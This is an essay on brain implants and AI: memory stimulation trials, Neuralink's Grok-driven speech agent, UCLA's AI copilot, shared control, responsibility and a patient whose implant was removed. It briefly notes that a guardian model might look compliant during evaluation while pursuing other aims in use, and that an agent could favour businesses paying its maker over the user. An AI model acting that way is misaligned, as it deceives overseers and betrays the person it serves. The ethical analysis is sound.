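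For at least three sessions, the researchers recorded brain activity without stimulating. They measured the strength of brain rhythms between 3 and 180 hertz at every electrode, and trained a classifier to distinguish the activity during words the patient later recalled from the activity during words they forgot. In later sessions, as the patient studied each word, the classifier estimated the probability that they would recall it. Whenever this fell below 0.5, the system stimulated the brain for half a second. On comparison lists, the system calculated the probability but did not stimulate, which let the researchers compare stimulated words with unstimulated ones that had equally low estimated probabilities of recall.

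The classifier was only moderately accurate. Given one word that a patient later recalled and one that they forgot, it assigned the recalled word a higher probability of recall 61% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. The system must therefore have stimulated the brain during many words that the patient would have recalled anyway.

Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the outer side of the temporal lobe, made patients 15% more likely to recall a word. They had recalled about 26% of the words in the recording sessions, so a 15% gain would bring them to about 30%, or about half a word more per list. They also did better on the unstimulated words just before and after, so helping one word did not impair recall of its neighbours. Stimulating other areas brought no benefit.

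Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues (2023), in *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, later found that 13 of their 47 patients had received stimulation at effectively random moments, because a programming error had mislabelled the data used to train the classifiers. These 13 patients provided a useful control. Recall rose by 10.4% in the patients with working classifiers and fell by a statistically insignificant 3.4% in the others. This suggests that timing matters, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

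### Why healthy people may gain less

Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, analysed 50 epilepsy patients and found an average gain of 12.4% with closed-loop stimulation. Patients who recalled less than about 30% of words without stimulation improved by 21.5%, while those who recalled more improved by only 2.8%, which could easily be chance.

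A poor memory leaves more lapses to correct, which is a more likely explanation for this contrast than a statistical artefact. An artefact could account for part of it, because a patient who happened to do badly on the unstimulated lists would seem both to have a poor memory and to improve on the other lists. But the same artefact should then have appeared among patients who received stimulation at random moments, and it did not.

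The results suggest that people with good memories have less to gain. Findings in patients with brain injury are consistent with those in patients with epilepsy. *Traumatic Brain Injury and Neuromodulation Techniques in Rehabilitation*, a review, describes a closed-loop experiment by Kahana and colleagues in which patients with traumatic brain injury recalled 19% more.

The patients also differ from healthy people in other ways. Epilepsy can damage memory, and the patients took the tests within days of brain surgery, while on at least some of their anti-seizure drugs. A gain from that starting point may only return them to what they could do when less impaired.

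The experiments may understate what stimulation could do. Healthy people have lapses too, so a system that detected them could in principle help. Surgeons had also placed the electrodes to find seizures, and choosing the best sites for improving memory might achieve more. In the 2023 study, closed-loop stimulation close to white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions, raised recall by 28%, while stimulation further away raised it by about 1%. But nobody knows whether a healthy brain would respond in the same way.

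### Stimulation through the scalp and the next implants

Researchers can test healthy people much more easily with stimulation that needs no surgery. The most common method passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. Erler and Müller report that it has a good safety record in both healthy people and patients, though its long-term effects are uncertain. Reviews that pool results for healthy adults have disagreed about whether it improves thinking. Some found no reliable effect from a single session, while others found modest gains. The current spreads widely, so it cannot target a small group of neurons as an implant can.

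Current trials of both methods are mainly for patients. *Personalized, home-based transcranial alternating current stimulation for memory improvement* (Bréchet, Bouhour and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of scalp stimulation for people with mild cognitive impairment, a condition that often precedes Alzheimer's disease. The trial randomly assigns participants to real or sham stimulation, and neither they nor their assessors know which they have received.

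Kahana, who helped lead the closed-loop experiments, now runs Nia Therapeutics, which is developing a permanent implant for memory loss after brain injury. The device has 60 channels across four brain regions. In March 2026, the company announced that it would apply that year to begin a first study in people. By then it had tested the implant in three sheep, according to Medical Device Network, and the US Food and Drug Administration had granted the device a designation that speeds up review.

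An earlier trial of an implant to treat memory loss failed on its main measure, Mo and colleagues report in their review. Doctors stimulated the fornix, a bundle of fibres leading out of the hippocampus, in 42 Alzheimer's patients. The failure shows how uncertain the step from experiment to therapy is. Mo and colleagues exclude enhancement from their review because they see no ethical consensus about it.

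### What a trial of augmentation would have to show

A trial of augmentation would need healthy volunteers with normal memories, and it would have to test them before surgery to detect any harm that the electrodes themselves do to memory. The experiments above cannot detect that harm because they compare stimulated and unstimulated trials in people who already have electrodes in their brains. After surgery, the researchers would switch the device on for a randomly chosen half of the volunteers, without telling anyone which half, and give both groups the same practice.

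A trial in healthy people would also have to be large. If the true gain for people with good memories is the 2.8% that Zhang and colleagues measured, and it varies between people as much as it did in their patients, even a simpler design that tested each volunteer with and without stimulation would need about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. An ethics committee is very unlikely to approve brain surgery on 200 healthy people for so small a benefit. A larger gain would need fewer volunteers, and Zhang's figures are compatible with a gain of up to about 10%.

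How much improvement would count depends on the definition. Erler and Müller require a result beyond what is normal for people, so turning an average memory into a fairly good one would not meet their definition, though the person might be quite satisfied with it.

The volunteers would have to remember more in daily life, for months and not just an hour, without losing other abilities. Someone who hoped to keep up with AI would also want evidence of better reasoning, which these memory experiments did not test. Because a phone can already store word lists, the implant would have to help with things a phone does badly, such as bringing the right fact to mind in the middle of an argument.

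## Speech implants that pass tasks to AI agents

A person who makes choices slowly can still get a lot done if each choice sets a capable system to work. In October 2026, Neuralink tried this in its VOICE trial with a man with ALS who has lost the ability to speak and move. He silently gives an instruction, and the AI model Grok then operates his computer. This gives part of the work to an AI and, unlike a memory implant, does not improve his own thinking, which raises the question of how far the result is still his doing.

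### From a wake phrase to a finished task

Engineers tested the prototype during a 72-hour session at the participant's home, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*. Users previously had to press a button to start and stop the speech decoder, but the new software detects from brain activity when the participant is trying to speak. To call the agent, he says "Hey Neuralink" in his head and then states the task.

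| Step | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| Deciding what he wants done and how to put it | The person |
| Detecting that he is trying to speak | The software, from his brain activity |
| Silently saying the wake phrase and the instruction | The person |
| Turning the signals into text | The software, guided by his attempt to speak |
| Working out what the text means and how to do it | Grok |
| Operating the computer | Grok |

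Suppose he asks for dinner at seven. He is a relevant agent with respect to whether dinner comes and when, because Grok would have ordered nothing without his instruction. He could also have named a restaurant, but he did not, so Grok decides the restaurant, the dishes and the price.

The decoder can change the instruction too. One participant in Neuralink's speech research produced 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors in the first week of use. If one word in 17 were wrong and the errors fell at random, a 12-word instruction would be decoded correctly only about half the time (0.942¹² ≈ 0.49). Many errors would be harmless, but a wrong name or a missing "not" could make Grok do the wrong thing.

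The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна reports that users can quickly correct misread text in Neuralink's app, and that Grok carries out commands by itself. The report mentions no step at which the participant approves Grok's plan. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that Neuralink has tested the new features with only one participant and has not published detailed figures on how accurately or reliably the link to Grok works.

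Neuralink's users had worked with Grok before, in a way that left them more control. Bradford Smith, the third person to receive the implant and the first with ALS, answered questions on the social network X in April 2025, and Grok drafted some of his replies. t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* asks whether Smith or Musk's software was really speaking. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* points out several em-dashes, which chatbots often use, in a reply that Smith said he was typing straight from his brain. But Smith could read a draft before he posted it, whereas an agent's actions on a computer may take effect before the user has seen them.

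### A copilot for a scalp interface

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested a more limited kind of help, in which the AI assists while the person keeps steering. They published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. An earlier version, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in detail.

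Three healthy people and one man with a spinal injury, participant S2, controlled a cursor while wearing a cap of scalp electrodes. S2, who cannot move his legs, attempted to move his left leg to send the cursor left, his right leg to send it right, and both to send it up. He kept still to send it down. The healthy participants used their hands and feet. People look where they want a cursor to go, and eye movements produce electrical signals, so a decoder can learn to rely on those signals instead of brain activity. The researchers prevented this by training the decoder on a task in which the target's position was unrelated to the movement they asked for.

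The participants then steered the cursor to one of eight small targets arranged in a circle and had to hold it there for half a second. The copilot received the cursor's position and the decoded velocity, but not the target the computer had assigned. It estimated how likely each target was from the movement so far and pulled the cursor towards the likely ones. The researchers had trained it on simulated users, rewarding it for movement towards the right target.

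With the copilot, the healthy participants hit 2.3 times as many targets a minute. The 2024 version of the paper reports that S2 hit 4.3 times as many, and the published version reports almost four times as many, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. The participants did not reach the target significantly sooner. Most of the gain came after they first touched it, when the median time they needed to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

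In this task, the copilot let participants make more choices a minute, but they still determined where the cursor went. A copilot that ignored their signals would have picked the right target about one time in eight, whereas the median success rate with the actual copilot was 100%. The copilot helps only when there is a short list of possible goals. Lee and colleagues say that for a task without one, such as free drawing, the system would work like an ordinary interface.

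In a second experiment the participants moved a robotic arm. A camera and an object-recognition model located four blocks and four crosses on a table. The participant steered, and whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of a block, the copilot picked it up. It put the block down in the same way near a cross. Without the copilot, participants had to hover over the right spot to trigger each action. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), the published paper, gives the number of attempts in which they moved the assigned block to the assigned cross:

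| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| S2 | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

An arm that moved a random block to a random cross would succeed about twice in 32 attempts, so S2's signals mattered even though he failed in most attempts. He did better when he had time to correct mistakes. When asked to place all four blocks in a set order, he got 93% of them to the right place, typically in six and a half minutes. In some of these runs, the copilot used an extra rule to guess which object he was heading for. Once, the arm passed over the block he needed and picked up another.

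The fourfold gain comes from one man, S2. The researchers also tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each, but could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue. S2's injury is low enough to spare his hands, so he is not among the people who most need such a device.

### How accuracy can rise while control falls

The simplest formula for shared control adds the user's command and the AI's in fixed proportions:

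u = (1 − w) h + w a

Here h is the command decoded from the user, a is the AI's command, and w is the AI's weight, between 0 and 1. T15's cursor worked roughly like this during calibration.

Suppose a man uses an implant to tell a machine whether to continue or stop, and he wants it to continue nine times out of ten. His command is +1 for "continue" and −1 for "stop", but the poor decoder adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. The AI has learned his habits and always commands +1. The machine continues if u is above zero and otherwise stops.

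When the AI has no weight, the machine does what he wants 69% of the time. If w is 0.75, his decoded command has to fall below −3 to outweigh the AI's. When he wants to stop, it averages −1, so it falls that low only 16% of the time. Other weights give:

| AI's weight | Right overall | Right when he wants to continue | Right when he wants to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.1% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 80.7% | 84% | 50% |
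| 0.75 | 89.5% | 98% | 16% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 100% | 0% |

As the AI's weight increases from 0 to 1, overall accuracy rises from 69% to 90%, but the user loses his influence over the outcome. Without the AI's help, wanting to continue rather than stop raises the chance that the machine continues by 38 percentage points. This difference falls to 14 points at a weight of 0.75 and to zero at a weight of 1. Anyone who compared these systems by overall accuracy would therefore choose the one that ignores what he wants.

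The AI's command may itself depend on what the user wants, so the AI's weight alone does not show how much control he has lost. UCLA's copilot inferred the target from the participant's signals, so even its own commands reflected his intention. Grok has all the weight once it takes over the computer, but what it does depends on the user's instruction. To measure control, researchers would have to vary what the user wants and see whether the outcome changes with it, especially when he wants something unusual.

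*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes systems in which a detected mental state triggers a fully automatic action. These systems can outperform direct control through a brain interface, yet users preferred more control. Lee and colleagues likewise warn that sharing control may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them.

### Feeling in control

The experiments suggest that when a machine takes over, people notice large mismatches but readily take credit for success.

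Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, studied a man with tetraplegia who had a 96-electrode array in his motor cortex. A decoder's output controlled a sleeve on his arm, which stimulated the muscles to move his hand. On each trial he tried to open or close his hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb. The sleeve then produced either the movement the decoder had detected or the opposite one. A virtual hand, displayed over his real hand, also showed either the detected movement or its opposite. He then said whether he had generated the movement. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) describe this procedure and analyse the data further in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*.

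He consistently said yes when both the sleeve and the virtual hand matched the decoded movement, and no when both were opposite. When only one matched, his answers varied, and it made little difference which one it was. He therefore sometimes said that he had generated the movement even though his real hand had done the opposite of the decoded movement. Bertoni and colleagues found that his answers when only one matched were related to the timing of a rhythm in his motor cortex about a quarter of a second before the hand moved. His sense of agency thus seems to have depended partly on the state of his brain beforehand, as well as on what he saw and felt.

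The participant in this experiment attempted a movement on every trial, so it does not show that people feel in control of actions they had no part in. Better evidence comes from studies with false feedback, which *Mine Works Better* reviews. In these studies, people imagine a movement to operate a scalp interface, but on some or all trials the computer produces a success regardless of their brain signals. Participants in one study felt agency although they had no control. In another, the false successes occurred up to three seconds away from the attempts that supposedly caused them. In a third, participants controlling a robot rated their sense of agency at 3.1 out of 7 when they genuinely succeeded 80% of the time, and at 4.6 when added false successes raised the rate to 90%.

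In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) found that people generally felt less in control when what they saw differed from what the decoder had detected. But when the false feedback corrected a badly controlled movement, they could feel strongly in control, and the feeling could grow with the size of the correction. A copilot also corrects badly controlled movements, so its users may well overestimate their own contribution.

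This can affect skill as well as belief. *Mine Works Better* cites a study in which flattering feedback improved the performance of people who were poor at operating the interface, but made people who were good at it worse.

### Responsibility for what the interface does

Such cases raise a different problem in law, which has traditionally understood an act as a willed bodily movement. A paralysed man who sends a threat through an implant moves no muscle. *Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert et al., 2019) argues that the law should widen its concept of action to include some, but not all, of the events people bring about through brain interfaces. It also argues that the law should distinguish between kinds of control, since someone may, for example, be able to start a movement without being able to guide it.

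In *When Thinking is Doing* (2020), Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu also want a wider definition, but they start by presuming that using an interface is broadly like any other action. They allow that some cases deserve a different moral judgement, because users may have limited control over the brain states that drive a device or may be unable to foresee what it will do.

Suppose the participant asks Grok to tell his brother that he can't lend him money, and Grok sends an insulting message. On Rainey's view, sending the message is the participant's act, but he could not have foreseen the insult. On Steinert's view, the participant's responsibility depends on how much control he had over the wording, and he had very little. Either way, it seems fair to hold him responsible for the refusal and not for the insult. If he had read the message and approved it, he would be responsible for both.

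A decoder error makes the case harder. If he meant to say he *can* lend the money and the decoder produced "can't", he didn't refuse. He might still be at fault for sending an important message unchecked through a system he knew to be unreliable, much as a driver is at fault for using a car with bad brakes. Neuralink would be responsible for the decoder, and xAI, the company that makes Grok, for the insult. But someone would first have to establish whether the decoder or Grok had failed.

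A wake phrase at least makes it less likely that a passing thought will count as a command. The user has to try to say specific words in order, which is much closer to a decision than a flash of anger is.

### The comparison with a human assistant

A director who asks an assistant to book a flight is still an agent, even though the assistant compares the fares and picks the seat. The same should be true of the man who gave the order if Grok settles its details. The comparison is especially apt for people with severe paralysis, who already depend on carers to carry out much of what they decide. Handing a task to an AI may make them more independent by letting them do it without asking another person.

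This reply rebuts the claim that delegating details ends agency. It doesn't show that delegating to Grok is as safe as delegating to a good assistant, who asks when an instruction is unclear, knows roughly what the director would object to, and can be held to account for a mistake. The director can also intervene in other ways, such as phoning the airline, while the participant may have to stop Grok through the same decoder that misread him.

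The assistant's loyalties also matter. A human assistant who took commissions from hotels would be betraying the director, and a court could find a breach of duty. It is less clear what an AI agent, or the company behind it, owes to the person whose brain signals direct it.

### A duty of loyalty for the AI layer

A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or a trustee, whom the law requires to put another person's interests first. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose extending fiduciary duties to AI models that interpret brain signals. They argue that users can't check how such a model has interpreted their signals, that it may act within milliseconds, and that it may use brain activity they aren't aware of. The model would owe users loyalty, care and confidentiality. Loyalty would rule out putting a company's profit ahead of users' welfare.

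In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' design, one model decodes the signals and proposes actions. A separate guardian model compares each proposal with written rules and blocks or redirects any that break them. Special limits would apply to signals that precede a conscious decision. If the system detected that a user was probably about to reach for a cup, it could make the robotic arm more responsive, but it would not start the movement until the user had consciously decided to reach. They also draft an amendment to California's privacy law that would forbid businesses to use neural data against the consumer's best interests, and they recommend independent audits.

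The duty of loyalty would be valuable for an agent like Grok. An agent that orders dinner or recommends a product could favour businesses that pay its maker, and a user who saw only the result would struggle to notice. There is no evidence that Grok has done this to Neuralink's participant, but Musk's companies supply both the implant and the agent, so there is no independent party between the participant and those companies.

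The guardian model would give less protection against misreading. It could check whether an action broke a rule, but it would have no independent information about what the user meant. If the decoder turned "can" into "can't", the message to the brother would break no rule about loyalty or confidentiality, and the guardian would let it through. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who propose the design but do not test it, acknowledge that a model trained on experts' ratings may learn to look compliant during evaluation while pursuing something else in use.

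They also exaggerate when they write that brain interface users lack the clear feedback that typing gives. Someone who dictates through a speech implant can read the words on a screen and correct them, as T15 does. The point applies better to an agent that infers what a user wants without being asked, or to a stimulator that adjusts itself.

Loyalty can also conflict with control, because what is good for someone may differ from what he chooses. A guardian might stop a user from sharing his brain data with a company it rated as untrustworthy, even if he had thought about the risk and accepted it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the system should instead warn him or offer a safer option, and pause to explain if he seems confused or under pressure. They also favour letting users overrule it. He needs that power to remain an agent who matters, because without it an AI could look after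 him well while his choices made no difference.

### Confirmation, veto and logs

*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design framework for virtual and augmented reality, recommends that agents propose an action, wait for approval and let the user undo the result. The same arrangement would suit a speech implant.

If Grok displayed the restaurant, the dishes and the price before ordering, the participant could approve or reject the details he had left out. He could also catch decoder errors, which a prompt that read only "Proceed?" would not reveal. Since approval takes time and attention, it makes sense to require it mainly for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, messages and deletions.

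The approval also has to pass through the decoder. If the decoder misreads one "no" in 20 as a "yes", a user who rejects ten plans a week will see an unwanted plan go ahead every two weeks on average. Requiring two separate approvals would reduce this to about once every 40 weeks, if the errors are independent.

A veto gives a user influence even when he doesn't use it, because using it would have changed the outcome. For this, he must notice what the agent is doing in time to stop it, and he needs a way to stop it that doesn't rely on the speech decoder. Smith could still move his eyes after losing his speech and the use of his limbs, so someone like him could use an eye tracker to stop the agent.

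Logs can show afterwards whether a mistake came from the user, the decoder or the agent, though they give the user no control at the time. The user's own impression is a poor substitute because people readily feel responsible for a machine's successes. A useful log would contain the decoded words, the plan Grok proposed, the user's approval and each action Grok took. It would not need the raw brain recordings, which might reveal things he never meant to say. Even the decoded words would record much of his private life, so he should keep the log himself and normally decide who may read it.

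## The patient whose implant was removed

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had an implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. She came to think of it as part of herself, but surgeons removed it after the company that made it ran out of money. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) presents her case as possible evidence that removing a device can infringe a patient's rights. The case also bears on merging with AI. A user can think of an assistant such as Grok as separate from himself, but people who merged with a company's product might lose part of themselves if the company failed.

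### What the device measured

Leggett took part in the first human trial of a device from NeuroVista, a company in Seattle. Surgeons in Melbourne implanted it in 15 people whose seizures had not responded to drugs. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019) describes how it worked. Sixteen electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded electrical activity, and wires under the skin carried the signals to a transmitter in the chest, which sent them to a hand-held unit. The unit estimated the risk of a seizure and showed a red light for high risk, white for intermediate and blue for low. The device did not stimulate the brain, so the patient had to respond, for instance by taking a drug or going somewhere safe.

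To build the algorithm, engineers tried more than 5,000 ways of summarising the signals, such as the average strength at one electrode or the correlation between two, and kept 288. For each patient's version, they chose a small number of these by comparing recordings from just before that patient's seizures with recordings from other times.

A warning light can seem accurate merely because it is often on. If it were red at random 30% of the time, it would be red before about 30% of seizures. The researchers therefore required the red light to predict more than 65% of seizures, and also more than a randomly timed light would. The algorithms for 11 of the 14 patients met both requirements. Warnings came 114 minutes before a seizure on average, with a range of 5 minutes to 16 hours. Many of the algorithms needed retraining about every four months.

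### Before, during and after

Leggett had about three seizures a month before the operation and rarely left the house. She once fell down some stairs during a seizure and broke her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with a piece of her rib. In Christine Kenneally's *New Yorker* article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021), Leggett said she had never had a self she could trust.

She received the implant in November 2010, aged 49. When the light turned red she took clonazepam, an anti-seizure drug, and the seizures stopped. The Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* reports that she had none during the two-year trial, but that can only be true of the period after the warnings began, because the algorithm first had to learn from about half a dozen of her seizures. She began to make decisions without worrying about what might happen, tried online dating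 and married a man she met that way. "We became one," she said of herself and the device.

In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her that the implant would have to come out. NeuroVista had spent $70 million and could not find new investors, and the implant's battery lasted only three years. Leggett tried to buy the device, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it. She was the last participant to give hers up. Afterwards she grieved and felt that she had left something behind. According to the Miami Herald, she also began having seizures again.

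By the time Kenneally visited her in January 2020, they had stopped. Leggett had learned to recognise a "flip-floppy" feeling that came before a seizure, and she took a pill when she noticed it. Before the implant, she had often been too confused after seizures to spot such signs. She had therefore kept some of the ability she gained with the device, though she still missed the device and said she would love another.

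### How much one account can show

Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania, first contacted Leggett in 2015, two years after the removal. The case report draws on six years of semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer starts from prepared questions but can follow up on whatever the participant raises. Leggett described life before and with the implant from memory, and losing the device may have made her years with it seem better than they were.

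Her seizure counts are uncertain too. When the trial's researchers compared patients' diaries with the brain recordings, one patient had noted only 6% as many seizures as the device recorded, and another had noted more than 13 times as many. Nobody has recorded Leggett's brain activity since the implant was removed, so her counts since then can't be checked in the same way.

Leggett is the best authority on how she felt, and her account is good evidence that removing an implant can cause lasting distress. It is much weaker evidence that joining with a machine changed who she was. She was free of seizures for the first time in decades, which could have made her more confident. Clonazepam also treats panic disorder, so the extra doses may have calmed her. She also fell in love. Interviews before the operation, and again while she had the implant, would have helped separate these influences.

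### Patients who felt estranged

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 participants, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. One ignored it and carried on as before. Another, Patient 3, said it made her feel she had no control, and she became depressed. Patient 6 described the device in nearly the same words that Leggett later used to journalists, so the study probably doesn't independently support the case report.

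Hannah Galvin, who had hoped to become a ballet dancer, joined the trial at 22. Her device flashed and beeped so often that she thought it was broken, according to Lawler (2023), in *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'*. In fact it was detecting more than 100 seizures a day, most of which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She came to feel that "there's somebody in my head and it's not me", and was greatly relieved when surgeons removed it. (The interview study does not name its participants, and Galvin's account is close enough to Patient 3's that the two may be the same case.)

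Galvin had coped with epilepsy by treating her seizures as short gaps in her life that she did not need to think about, and the device made this impossible. The warnings were also less useful to her. Leggett could take a pill when her light turned red, but Galvin could not take one a hundred times a day. The difference between them may be due as much to what each could do with the information as to how they saw themselves.

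Gilbert, Cook and colleagues suggest that trials might turn away people who already struggle with how their illness affects their self-image. This could have spared Patient 3. But Patient 6 said epilepsy had caused her depression and anguish, so the same rule might have excluded her, the participant who benefited most.

### Does deep brain stimulation change personality?

A larger dispute about implants and the self concerns deep brain stimulation. Kenneally describes a French study from 2006 in which the treatment worked, but within two years 65% of patients had seen their marriage or relationship break down and 64% wanted to leave their careers. One patient felt like an electronic doll. Philosophers wrote a lot about such reports.

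In 2018 Gilbert and two colleagues argued that this literature had become a bubble. They found that only 12.5% of first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link between stimulation and changes in personality or identity, and that all eight studies that had investigated the question lacked a control group, according to the summary in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018). Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen add in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020) that unfounded claims may frighten patients away from an operation that would help them. Gilbert's criticism of single case reports applies equally to his own later paper about Leggett.

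Pugh and colleagues agree that the changes seem rare, but they doubt that better trials would reveal the cause. Suppose a patient becomes impulsive when doctors switch the stimulator on and returns to normal when they switch it off. If his tremor also stops only while the stimulator is on, the current might be changing his personality directly, or he might be reacting to feeling well. To tell these apart, researchers would need similar patients who had improved just as much without stimulation. Few such patients exist, because doctors often use stimulation as a last resort. Pugh and colleagues argue that the changes matter morally whatever causes them.

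Some evidence does suggest that the implant's electrical current can cause behavioural or psychiatric symptoms. Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen describe a study by Mosley and colleagues of ten Parkinson's patients who developed such symptoms after the operation. The symptoms eased when doctors adjusted the stimulation or moved the electrode.

Recent studies of typical patients are more reassuring. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* followed 49 people with Parkinson's disease, who named the traits they most feared losing. Both the patients and their care partners rated those traits more highly after the operation. *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* found no significant difference in personality between patients with stimulation and patients on drugs alone. Both groups differed from healthy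 people, which suggests that the disease itself affects personality. These averages can hide a few people who change drastically, however. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, also point to a lack of randomised trials.

Leggett's device only recorded brain activity, so it could not have altered her personality through electrical stimulation. Apart from any effect of the surgery, it must have changed her through what she learned from its lights and how she responded.

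### Otto's notebook

The device could still have been part of her if a person's mind can include things outside the body, as the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. In their view, it doesn't matter that the notebook is outside his body.

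Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily find what he needs in it, and trusts it automatically. They add, more tentatively, that he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time and wrote it down for that reason. They do not think that every reference book is part of its reader's mind.

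Leggett had reliable access to her device. She was supposed to keep the hand-held unit with her at all times and almost always did, though she took it off to walk down the aisle at her wedding because it did not go with her dress. Otto could also leave his notebook at home for an afternoon and still have reliable access to it. Her access depended on NeuroVista to retrain the algorithm and on a battery that would run out, but biological memory can fail too, and it is still part of a person who may later lose it.

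She could easily get the information by glancing at a light. She also trusted it, comparing the device to an alarm clock and taking her medicine when the light turned red. The participant who ignored the warnings did not meet this condition of trust, and neither did Galvin while she thought her device was faulty. On Clark and Chalmers's view, then, identical hardware could be part of one patient's mind but not another's.

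The device fails the condition about earlier acceptance, because each warning was new to her. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this condition is necessary, since people can acquire beliefs without consciously considering them. But it shows that the device, unlike Otto's notebook, worked more like a sense than a memory. Many people with epilepsy have an aura, a sensation that comes before some seizures. Leggett's "flip-floppy" feeling now prompts her to take a pill, just as the red light once did. If the feeling is part of her mind, Clark and Chalmers could ask why the light was not.

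### Coupled to a mind or part of one

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that this kind of argument confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a calculation, but the pencil does not think. A smoke alarm does not become part of someone's mind because she trusts it and sleeps soundly. Adams and Aizawa also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them. Leggett's light, too, meant danger only because engineers had chosen red to signal it.

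Clark replies that nobody supposes the notebook thinks by itself. A single neuron doesn't think either, yet it is part of a system that does. A part matters because of the role it plays in the whole. As for meaning, people can reason by picturing words or diagrams in their heads, and this is still thinking even though the symbols get their meanings from convention.

The reply answers the charge of simple confusion, but it leaves open how closely the role must match. Loosely described, a smoke alarm has the same role as the red light, since it detects danger and prompts someone to act. NeuroVista's device was more closely tied to Leggett because it read her own brain with an algorithm fitted to her seizures. But a nurse who watched the recordings and phoned her with warnings would have done much the same, and few people would call the nurse part of Leggett's mind. The case for counting the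 device as part of her mind is therefore weaker than the case for Otto's notebook, which holds what he has learned.

Leggett's conviction that she and the device were one does not prove that it was part of her. *Consent in flux* (2026) cites a user of a robotic arm who stopped saying that she moved the arm and began to say "I moved". Such feelings show how well someone has learned to use a device, but, like the sense of agency, they can give a false idea of where the person ends.

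### Removal, company failure and updates

A device can be part of a person without being part of her mind. An artificial hip is one example, and nobody supposes that its manufacturer may take it back over an unpaid bill. Leggett had a similar claim to keep the electrodes in her head. The unit that did the calculations was outside her body, so it would count as part of her only if an argument like Clark and Chalmers's succeeds.

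Marcello Ienca, a co-author of the case report, compares removing such a device without consent to removing an organ, and would allow it only when medically necessary. The report invokes the right to physical and mental integrity in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, though the Charter does not apply in Australia. It also suggests that the implant created a new person whom the company failed to preserve. Whether that could be literally true depends on one's theory of personal identity. Leggett, however, remembers life before, during and after the implant, and grieves as someone who survived its removal.

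Tubig and Gilbert (2023), in *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again*, point out that surgeons already need a patient's consent to remove an implant. The company's power comes from being able to stop supporting the device. Refusing surgery would have left Leggett with electrodes in her head, a flat battery and no warnings. She needed someone to replace the battery, retrain the algorithm and treat any infection. Only a few specialised centres can do this for an experimental brain implant, whereas any hospital with a cardiology service can look after a pacemaker.

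If the device was part of her, NeuroVista's investors had no more claim to it than to any other part of her body, and the company should not have implanted it without arranging for its upkeep. If it was a tool, the company still owed her a lot, because it had encouraged her to rely on something she could not replace. In either case, sponsors could set money aside before the first operation and arrange for someone else to take over the software if they fail. This would make trials more expensive, and some might never start. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* raises the question of whether manufacturers should keep their intellectual property in devices that have become part of someone's body. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review, reports growing recognition that existing law may be inadequate, and identifies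 no study of what removal means legally for a patient's brain data.

Sometimes the end of a trial leaves no good option. Ian Burkhart, a paralysed man whose implant let him move his hand, had it removed in 2021 after seven and a half years, when funding ran out. He could only use it in the laboratory, and the skin around the connector in his scalp had become infected. Tubig and Gilbert recommend that researchers prepare participants for the loss and offer counselling afterwards, but Leggett received no counselling.

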